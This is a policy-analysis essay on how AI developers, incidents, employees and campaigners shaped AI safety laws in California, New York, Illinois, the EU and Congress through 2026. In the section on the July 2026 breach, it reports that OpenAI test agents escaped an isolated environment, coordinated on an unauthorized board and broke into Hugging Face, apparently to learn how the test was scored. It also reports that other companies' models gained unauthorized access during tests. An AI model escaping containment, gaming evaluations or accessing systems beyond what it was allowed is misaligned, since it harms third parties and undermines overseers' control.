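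State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in early 2024. As it stood in June, the bill would have covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The bill required developers to write a safety and security protocol, much the same as a safety framework, before training such a model. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of, for example, enabling a biological attack with mass casualties. Developers could not release a model that posed such a risk, and from 2028 they would need a certificate from an outside auditor accredited by a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The bill therefore reached step 3 on the scale of strictness (mandatory audits). It also reached part of step 4, because the attorney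 general could ask a court to stop a dangerous release.

The state Senate had already passed an earlier version, without the audit requirement, by 32 votes to 1, with little help from the industry. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that no Big Tech company publicly supported the bill. Google registered as opposed unless it was amended, and Meta registered "concerns". In a letter quoted by Local News Matters, Google claimed the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

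In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written, but would if legislators made a long list of changes. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to penalize a company for inadequate safety measures before any harm occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which measures worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. It proposed that each developer publish a framework and decide what went into it. The state could punish developers for failing to follow their frameworks or for lying about them. The core of the proposal, as Anthropic described it, was that a developer would share legal liability if its poor framework contributed to a catastrophe.

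Wiener amended the bill in August. Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares them with Anthropic's main requests and with SB 53, which California passed a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
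| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Gone, but an existing agency took over its main duties | No new regulator |
| Before any harm, penalize only dishonesty, failure to follow the framework, or imminent catastrophe | Penalties only for harm or imminent risk, though a court could still intervene earlier | Penalties for breaking disclosure duties or the company's own framework |
| Make liability after a catastrophe depend partly on the framework's quality | Added | No new liability |
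| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Still 72 hours | 15 days |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Checks stayed | No checks |
| Drop uniform public prices for AI models and computing | Gone | No price rules |

The amendments also made parts of the bill stricter. The state's rules for auditors became binding, and developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, rather than only file them with the state. But Ari Kagan, a toolmaker who supported the bill, told CalMatters (2024) that losing the Frontier Model Division weakened it. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, complained that the attorney general could no longer sue for negligence before a catastrophe.

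Anthropic had predicted that its changes would broaden support for the bill, but there is little sign that they did. A coalition letter that the trade association CCIA (2024) published on August 23 says the amendments "fail to address the vast majority of the bill's core concerns". Some members of Congress acknowledged the improvements but still objected (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The Assembly approved the bill 49 to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate then passed the amended text 29 to 9, a narrower margin than the earlier version had won in the spring. Opponents had spent the summer campaigning, so the original text might have done even worse by August. But the bill had already passed the Senate once without Anthropic's amendments.

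Developers disagreed widely about the bill, as two of their letters dated August 21 show. OpenAI (2024) opposed it, arguing that rules for frontier models should be federal. It cited the White House's voluntary commitments and President Biden's executive order as evidence that the federal government was already acting, though the order lasted only another five months. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Only 15 months earlier, Altman had asked Congress to license frontier models.

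The other letter was from Anthropic to Governor Gavin Newsom. Anthropic (2024) judged that legislators had compromised with it and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could feasibly comply, which contradicted much of what the rest of the industry was saying. It also listed its remaining concerns, including the new rules for auditors. Some people read the letter as support and others as neutrality. Critics in the safety movement thought it undermined the main political reason for having a safety-minded company at the frontier, because Anthropic had not asked Newsom to sign a strict bill when it had the chance. Some of them also alleged that Anthropic was more hostile to regulation in private, but their sources declined to go on the record.

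### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024) objected that because the bill regulated models by their size and cost, it would miss small models that might be just as dangerous and apply strict standards to harmless uses of large ones. None of Anthropic's amendments addressed this objection, and Anthropic had wanted the same threshold, with a power to narrow it further.

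But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. So his objection to size thresholds can't have been decisive, at least not for a milder law. In the veto message, he had also conceded to Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers should have safety protocols, and that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about these threats. He appointed a working group of academics and other experts to recommend an approach, and Wiener drew on its report for SB 53.

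The new bill required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a powerful new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protected employees who report dangers. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Wiener announced the bill online with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

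SB 53 is close to what Anthropic proposed in a July 2024 letter, but it omits the part Anthropic then considered most important. The letter argued that companies should be free to write their own frameworks because the threat of liability would push them to write good ones. SB 53 gives them that freedom without the threat. Anthropic (2025) still endorsed it on September 8, 2025, contrasting it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. It suggested three improvements: a threshold less likely to miss powerful models, more detail about tests, and authority for regulators to update the rules. It did not ask for liability or audits.

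OpenAI opposed SB 53. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to include the EU's code of practice and federal testing agreements in any "compliance pathway" (OpenAI, 2025). Under this proposal, PYMNTS reported, California would presume that a company that had signed the European code complied with the state's rules. Meta waited until the legislature had passed the bill, then called it a step in the right direction. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, gives a fair idea of how the press saw it.

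Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, when it was close to its final vote. A company that endorses bills already likely to pass would also have endorsed it then. But Anthropic had been asking for a law of roughly this kind for over a year, and Newsom could no longer assume that every developer would oppose the bill.

### Audits in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it, and Jack Clark of Anthropic criticized it. Legislators then agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53, though they kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December.

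New York also initially passed an audit requirement, but it disappeared during months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Lawyers who compared the statutes, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, found no audit requirement in New York's law. They are more likely to be right than WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), which describes the law as requiring a single audit.

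Amodei counts the RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. The company may have helped with the final version, but the legislature had already passed a stricter one while Anthropic's head of policy was criticizing it.

Illinois legislators modeled SB 315 on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and added the audits that those states had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, making it the first American law on step 3. From 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it is complying. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and requires developers to set up a channel for employees to report dangers anonymously and receive monthly updates.

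This time OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, while TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, which all represent technology companies, opposed it. The Daily Herald reports that the bill passed the House unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

The best test of a developer's influence would compare two similar legislatures, and New York and Illinois come close. Both are large states with Democratic governors, and they considered requiring audits within about a year of each other. The audits were dropped in New York, where the industry mostly resisted, but survived in Illinois, where the two best-known developers supported the bill. This is the best American evidence that developers helped get a stricter rule into law. It isn't conclusive, because Illinois legislators also had two existing statutes to copy and acted after a year in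 which AI had become much more capable and more frightening to voters. The developers may have changed their minds for the same reasons as the legislators.

California has considered two bills that would help supply the auditors an audit law requires, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed both. AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state and meet standards of conduct. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer could use the certificate as a defense in court if its model harmed someone. Because SB 813 offered developers this protection, supporting it is weaker evidence of a company's motives than supporting AB 1405. OpenAI also reportedly supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harm. A company might reasonably accept an annual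 audit to avoid billions of dollars in damages.

### Keeping the states out

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. This preemption (step 0) would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either took effect. OpenAI, Meta and Google supported federal preemption, and Google also supported a light federal framework. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta worked to pass the ban. Anthropic opposed it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

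The companies agree on more than this suggests. OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork" of state rules and wanted national standards. Anthropic used the same word when it endorsed SB 53, and said it would prefer federal rules. They disagree about what should happen until Congress passes those rules. If Congress overrides state laws first, developers have no legal duties on catastrophic risk until it agrees on new ones, and those who prefer that can block them. If state laws stay in force until Congress replaces them, companies that dislike the patchwork have a reason to help pass a federal law.

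Anthropic opposed the ban on state AI laws, against every other large developer and the administration's wishes, but its opposition probably wasn't decisive. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected, as had many Republican governors, who could offer a Republican senator more votes than an AI company could. In December 2025 Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By September 2026, senators were negotiating the bill that paired preemption with a federal power to block unsafe models, and supporters of regulation might by then accept preemption in exchange for stricter rules.

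### The European Union

The European Commission's original 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. When EU legislators moved to cover those models, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the change, mostly in private. OpenAI argued in 2022 that a system like GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. No similar lobbying by Anthropic is publicly known. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had more success because their home governments backed their position in late 2023.

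The EU adopted binding rules anyway. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act covers part of step 4, but developers don't need permission to release a model.

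The Act left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published the final text in July 2025. Developers attended separate workshops with the drafters, and civil society groups complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Developers who sign the chapter on safety and security agree to write a framework, send regulators a report on each model and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

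The European rules are stricter than any American law on frontier models, and the EU passed them over the objections of most large developers. This weakens the claim that governments need a supportive developer before they can act. The rules also helped the developers' critics elsewhere, because companies that had accepted the code in Europe had a harder time arguing that similar duties would be impossible in California. OpenAI instead argued for harmonizing the European and Californian rules.

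The companies' positions on these laws varied more than their general statements about regulation would suggest.

| Law or proposal | Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | 3 and part of 4 | Asked for changes, then said benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Opposed | Google opposed it unless amended, Meta had "concerns" |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | 0 | Opposed | Supported preemption | Supported preemption |
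| EU AI Act and code of practice (2024 and 2025) | 2 to 4 | Signed the code | Lobbied against parts of the Act, signed the code | Both lobbied against parts of the Act; Google signed the code, Meta refused |
| SB 53 (2025) | 2 | Endorsed | Opposed | Meta gave mild praise after it passed |
| RAISE Act (2025) | 2 as signed | Criticized it, later claimed to have helped pass it | Supported the signed version | Their trade groups opposed it |
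| SB 315 (2026) | 3 | Supported | Supported | Their trade groups opposed it |

### From company policy to legal duty

Each of these safety laws includes some version of the safety framework, a practice that began inside the industry. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, after the nonprofit now called METR helped develop the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks.

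Legislators soon cited these policies to justify regulating the companies that had written them. In June 2024, the Assembly committee defended SB 1047 partly on the grounds that its risk assessments matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". Senator Scott Wiener made the same case for SB 53 in a press release from his office, which describes the bill as a way to codify the companies' voluntary commitments. Google and OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that a written safety framework was unworkable, because each had already published one.

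This is the strongest case for developer influence, and it didn't depend much on access to policymakers. Anthropic could have published its framework without meeting a legislator, and OpenAI's framework was useful to Wiener even while OpenAI was lobbying against him. But Anthropic's letters seem to have affected how the practice became law. Anthropic asked that companies write their own frameworks and that the state enforce honesty about them, and SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 all work roughly this way.

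The laws raised the standard mainly by creating a new duty for developers that had no framework or ignored the one they had. They changed less for other developers. Anthropic said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed. It argued for a law on the grounds that competition might otherwise tempt companies to drop those practices.

The American laws only partly prevent this. A developer that wants to do less can publish a weaker framework and follow that. SB 53 requires it to explain the change publicly, but the state can't reject the new version. Anthropic showed how easily a framework can change when it rewrote its own in February 2026 and dropped a promise to pause development. The audits in Illinois have the same limit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework,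 not whether the framework is any good or the model is safe. Some frameworks also contain lines that a company can't break, such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

Legislators in the United States have required companies to have a safety framework but let them decide how demanding to make it. The EU went further by letting regulators judge whether a company's measures are adequate.

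### What would have passed anyway

Mandatory audits are the clearest test of whether the Overton window moved, because they failed in 2024 and became law in Illinois in 2026 with votes from mainstream politicians of both parties. Opponents' arguments also changed. In 2024 a letter from startup founders warned that SB 1047 could "kill California tech". In 2026 the TechNet representative Ninia Linero told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Her complaint would be much weaker if someone wrote the standards, so it is more about how to audit than whether to. The complaint may also have been the most effective way to delay the bill.

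It is much less clear that developers caused the change. California's legislature had already voted for audits in August 2024, when it passed the amended SB 1047 despite opposition from most of the industry. New York's legislature passed a strict bill over similar opposition. State legislators therefore seem to have considered audits acceptable before any large developer endorsed them.

The governors were the obstacle. Newsom vetoed a bill that most developers opposed, then signed a milder one that Anthropic endorsed. Hochul signed only after the bill had been weakened. Pritzker signed the strictest of the three laws, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. Governors have to worry about companies leaving the state and about donors to a future national campaign, so the industry's position may well matter more to them than to a legislator with a safe seat. If so, a developer's support is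 most useful late in the process, when a bill has the votes but still needs a signature. Three cases can't establish this, especially as Newsom and Hochul signed laws that required less than the bills they had rejected.

California would probably have passed something like SB 53 without any developer's support, because Wiener had promised to try again, Newsom had asked for a new approach, and his own working group had recommended one. The EU would still have passed its Act and probably adopted its code. Illinois is less certain. The bill could have lost many supporters and still passed, but if OpenAI and Anthropic had joined the trade groups in opposing it, legislators might have dropped the audits before voting, as New York's legislators did.

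Wiener and the bill's sponsors may deserve more credit for SB 53 than any company. Their first bill failed, but it gave Newsom a reason to set up the working group, and it made a disclosure law look like a moderate compromise. Anthropic spent 2024 asking for the moderate version, and might not have got it if others had not been asking for more.

### Are these laws too weak to matter?

Some people in AI safety think SB 53 and the RAISE Act will barely reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Neither law lets a state stop a dangerous model, and most of what they require was already common practice among the leading companies. The penalties are small too. The maximum under the Illinois law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. The smallest company that the audit requirement covers has $500 million in annual revenue, so a first violation would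 cost it at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, which is at least $10 million for any model it covered.

The difference from SB 1047 may be smaller than it looks, though. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported that bill, wrote that it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The newer laws also require this, but they leave out the threat of serious consequences when a policy is bad.

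Supporters reply that a disclosure law is worth having because it makes stricter laws easier to write. Illinois is one good example because its legislators reused most of the California and New York texts and had only audits left to argue about. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "what is essentially a national framework" without Congress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the audit requirement to create a market for auditors, which any stricter regime would need. The laws also protect employees who report that a company is hiding something, and a single well-informed employee could reveal more than a year of published reports would.

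This reply is persuasive as long as legislators keep building on the first law. If they stop there, the critics are right about its value. Developers' behavior since then is mildly encouraging. Anthropic endorsed a law without audits in 2025 and one with audits in 2026, and OpenAI went from opposing disclosure in California to supporting audits in Illinois. Alex Goryachev reports on his personal blog that OpenAI went further in August 2026 and asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding monitoring of models during training and tougher cybersecurity rules. He writes that the company made the request because one of its unreleased models had escaped from a test environment in July. If that is accurate, the accident did more to change OpenAI's position on SB 53 than two years of argument from Wiener or Anthropic.

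## Who or what moved the debate in 2026?

American politicians changed their positions in the same months as OpenAI did. In June 2026, Axios judged that Anthropic's proposal to let the government block dangerous models went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By late September, senators had been negotiating over a draft that included a similar power, and two members of Congress had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in most fields).

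Developers had asked for stricter rules, campaigners outside the companies had been asking for them for longer, and AI models had broken into other companies' computers. Any of these could explain the change. The order of events helps separate their effects, though politicians may have acted for other reasons.

| Date (2026) | Event | What politicians did in the following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Trump creates a voluntary process for sharing models before release (step 1) |
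| July 11 to 13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Sanders tells three companies to pause or face legislation (step 5) |
| July 28 | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Sanders and Casar announce a ban on superintelligence (step 5), and ten House members ask for faster votes on pending bills |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Newsom speeds up a law on independent oversight (roughly step 3) |
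| September 12 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announces a plan to regulate AI |
| September 23 | Altman and Amodei brief the UN Security Council | Trump and six executives sign the White House Accord (step 1) |
| November 3 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | House members form an AI safety caucus and rework a bill to add audits (step 3) |

### Before the breach

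The federal government responded mildly to Mythos, the model that found thousands of security flaws. In June, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Developers already had similar voluntary arrangements with the government's testing institute. Illinois went further with its audit law, which Governor Pritzker signed in July. The state's regular legislative session ends in May, so the July breach probably didn't influence the law, though Mythos may have.

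Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had asked for much more before Mythos appeared. On March 25 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed national safeguards. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without such safeguards. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to pause AI development for humanity's safety and to protect workers and electricity customers. The bill belongs at least partly on step 5, since developers need new data centers to train much larger models.

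Sanders's office quoted industry leaders in support. Demis Hassabis had said in January that he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. A month later, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. Both statements were conditional, and neither man had asked for a ban on data centers. Sanders could still use these public remarks to say that the people building the technology agreed with him about slowing down, and he didn't need to have met either man to do so.

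### The breach and the ban

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. The agents got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during tests, and that Meta acknowledged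 a similar case.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from people who work at the leading AI companies, followed on July 28. Sanders said more than 1,000 people had signed it, in a post quoted in NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). The signatories warned that AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it, and asked the international community to create what Sanders called a "pause button". This was milder than asking for a pause, because governments could build the mechanism and never use it.

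In a letter of August 10 to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, Sanders (2026) asked for the pause itself, citing the breach, the employees' warning and news that people had used AI to create new viruses. He also quoted the companies' promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and OpenAI and Meta had said in 2025 that they would halt development under certain conditions. Sanders told them to keep their word or the Senate would act. The promises had carried no penalty, and Anthropic had already dropped its own, but Sanders could use them to argue for a law with severe penalties.

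On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and superintelligence would be permanently illegal. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, lists prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, meaning the government would dissolve them.

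The bill's reach depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. The definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk quotes a summary that also covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The broader wording might apply to models already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's president said that its new model, Astra, might count as artificial general intelligence.

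Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He has run for president twice, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so the idea had reached well-known politicians. But Sanders is 85 and has less reason than most senators to worry about a future election, so his support is weak evidence that an ordinary senator could safely support a ban. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass.

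Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties asked House leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, citing the agents that had escaped, according to ExecutiveGov. Their request is better evidence of a shift. They wanted much less than Sanders did, but they are the kind of politicians the Overton window is supposed to constrain.

### Insiders speak out

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and warned that AI could kill all humans. He reportedly gave up his unvested shares in the company by leaving.

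Four days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, though he said Meta had delayed a model for safety reasons.

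Two governors acted soon afterwards. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, ordered state agencies to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore announced his plan on September 22. The Los Angeles Times describes both moves as part of a rush in recent weeks by possible presidential candidates to show they took AI seriously. Both governors could have been responding to the essay, Coxon, the breach or each other.

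Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council the next day, a Wednesday. Sanders and Casar presented their full bill the same day, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) covered both events. The briefing therefore did not influence the bill's timing, and most of the bill's content had been public for three weeks. On September 25 the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, but the Los Angeles Times had already reported that AI safety would be central to Trump's talks with Xi Jinping.

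Trump was the person developers most needed to persuade, and they failed. Within two days of Amodei's essay, he had dismissed calls for guardrails, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the UN on September 22, he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." By then Amodei, Altman and Musk had all publicly favored more government oversight. Developers had unusually good access to Trump, but he still would not support binding rules.

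Trump moved a little. In December 2025 he had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which was an attempt at step 0. In September 2026 he announced that he would appoint an official to lead AI policy, and he signed the Accord, which is step 1. Neither decision required him to stop opposing state AI laws.

### What the midterms measured

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and they think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI. Exit polls partly support this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities in every contested Senate state opposed having one in their community. Most Republicans opposed them too, but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

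Other polls suggest that AI decided few votes. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank skeptical of AI regulation, cites an October poll in which less than 1 percent of the electorate called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked the subject tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. Yet 55 percent of Ohio voters and 57 percent of Texas voters called it a crucial or major factor. These numbers are compatible because a voter can call many issues major but name only one as the most important.

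The Democratic victory also had obvious causes other than AI. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump and found that most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran had been a mistake. The Cato Institute noted that people who cared about AI were more likely to vote Democratic, but many of them may have been Democrats already.

The questions also combined AI with data centers, so a farmer worried about water and an engineer worried about human extinction would give the same answer. In another poll, 53 percent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. A politician could satisfy much of this concern by having a data center built elsewhere, without requiring anything of the company whose models run there.

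Still, members of Congress behaved after the election as though voters wanted action on safety. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her version would override only weaker state laws. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders that trains no models, asked Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (step 4).

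### Politicians catching up with voters

Most Americans had wanted AI regulation for years. In a July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found in 2025 that 64 percent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever.

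Advocates paid for some of these polls, and people can agree that rules are good without having thought about their drawbacks. But the nonpartisan Pew Research Center found a similar mood. The share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. The largest shift Pew recorded came in the months after ChatGPT's release, almost three years before Mythos.

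This suggests that politicians were catching up with voters in 2026. If voters set the limits of what a politician can safely support, as Overton thought, mandatory safety rules were inside the window well before any developer asked for the power to block releases. Salience is probably what changed in 2026. An 80 percent majority gives a senator little reason to act if nobody in it will base their vote on the issue, and she may not know the majority exists.

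Local fights over data centers made that majority visible before Mythos or the breach. By March, over 100 communities had adopted moratoriums and 12 states were considering them. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centers near their homes. Politicians find it harder to ignore a crowd at a town meeting than a poll, even when most of the people there came to complain about electricity prices.

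### Testing the three explanations

Incidents fit the timing of the federal bills best. Interest in mandatory rules rose quickly after July, and politicians cited the escaped agents as their reason. The incidents explain less about Sanders, who had wanted a pause since at least March. The breach gave him a good occasion to press for one. The ten House members are a stronger case, since they asked for urgency and cited the incidents as the reason. But the July incidents cannot explain the local moratoriums in the spring, and they probably don't explain the Illinois law either.

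The evidence that developers' advocacy moved the debate is mixed. Amodei called for a power to block releases in June, and senators were negotiating over one by September, so the timing is consistent with his having influenced them. He may have supplied some of the draft's content, or at least made it harder to dismiss as the idea of people who don't understand AI. However, Sanders announced the ban nine days before "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared, and Amodei had not asked for a ban. OpenAI, too, asked California for stricter rules after its own model escaped. Incidents may therefore have changed developers' and politicians' positions at the same time.

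Employees may have had more effect than their employers. Sanders cited the employees' letter in August and September, and several of them endorsed his bill. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who said he was not speaking for the company, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These employees can use the technical knowledge that supporters of developers value without being included in policymaking, although they do need a frontier developer to employ them.

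Campaigners outside the companies asked for a ban first. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories ranged from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Sanders attended a conference on the subject with Bannon in September 2026. Years of pressure can't alone explain why the bill came that month, but they could explain why, as in Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs, a proposal for a ban was ready when the breach created demand for a response.

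The same few companies built the models, disclosed most of the incidents and lobbied for new rules, so a timeline can't fully separate these explanations. Hugging Face would have made the attack public without OpenAI's help, but it might never have learned that hundreds of agents had coordinated it. Sanders was able to quote the agents' messages in his announcement only because investigators had seen OpenAI's records. Mythos is a harder case, because crediting Anthropic with the political effect of its warnings means crediting it for a danger it helped to create. Perhaps another company would have built a similar model a few months later and said less about it.

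Comparing countries would help separate the effect of the breach from the effect of developers' lobbying, because governments everywhere could learn about the breach in the same week. If legislators wrote similar bills in countries where developers lobby less, that would be a reason to attribute more of the change to the breach.

### Asking for everything

Several campaign groups think people who want a halt should say so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which once did mainly technical research, now argues for an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. ControlAI lobbies legislators for a ban, and PauseAI organizes protests. Their position is the opposite of Jack Clark's view that small steps in policy can achieve a lot.

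They argue first that if experts who fear extinction ask only for disclosure, a legislator may reasonably conclude that disclosure is enough. Many people may also share the fear but keep quiet because they think nobody else does, and each person who speaks openly makes it easier for the next. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in 2025 that listeners take the danger more seriously when a speaker states it plainly rather than with embarrassment. He relied largely on his own conversations, and people who agree to meet MIRI may be unusually receptive. ControlAI has a more concrete result, with more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties publicly backing its campaign. But backing a campaign is a much smaller commitment than voting for a ban, and Britain still has no frontier AI law.

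Some supporters add that an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. Social scientists call this a positive radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested it on other movements in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied the second group's tactics and agenda. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

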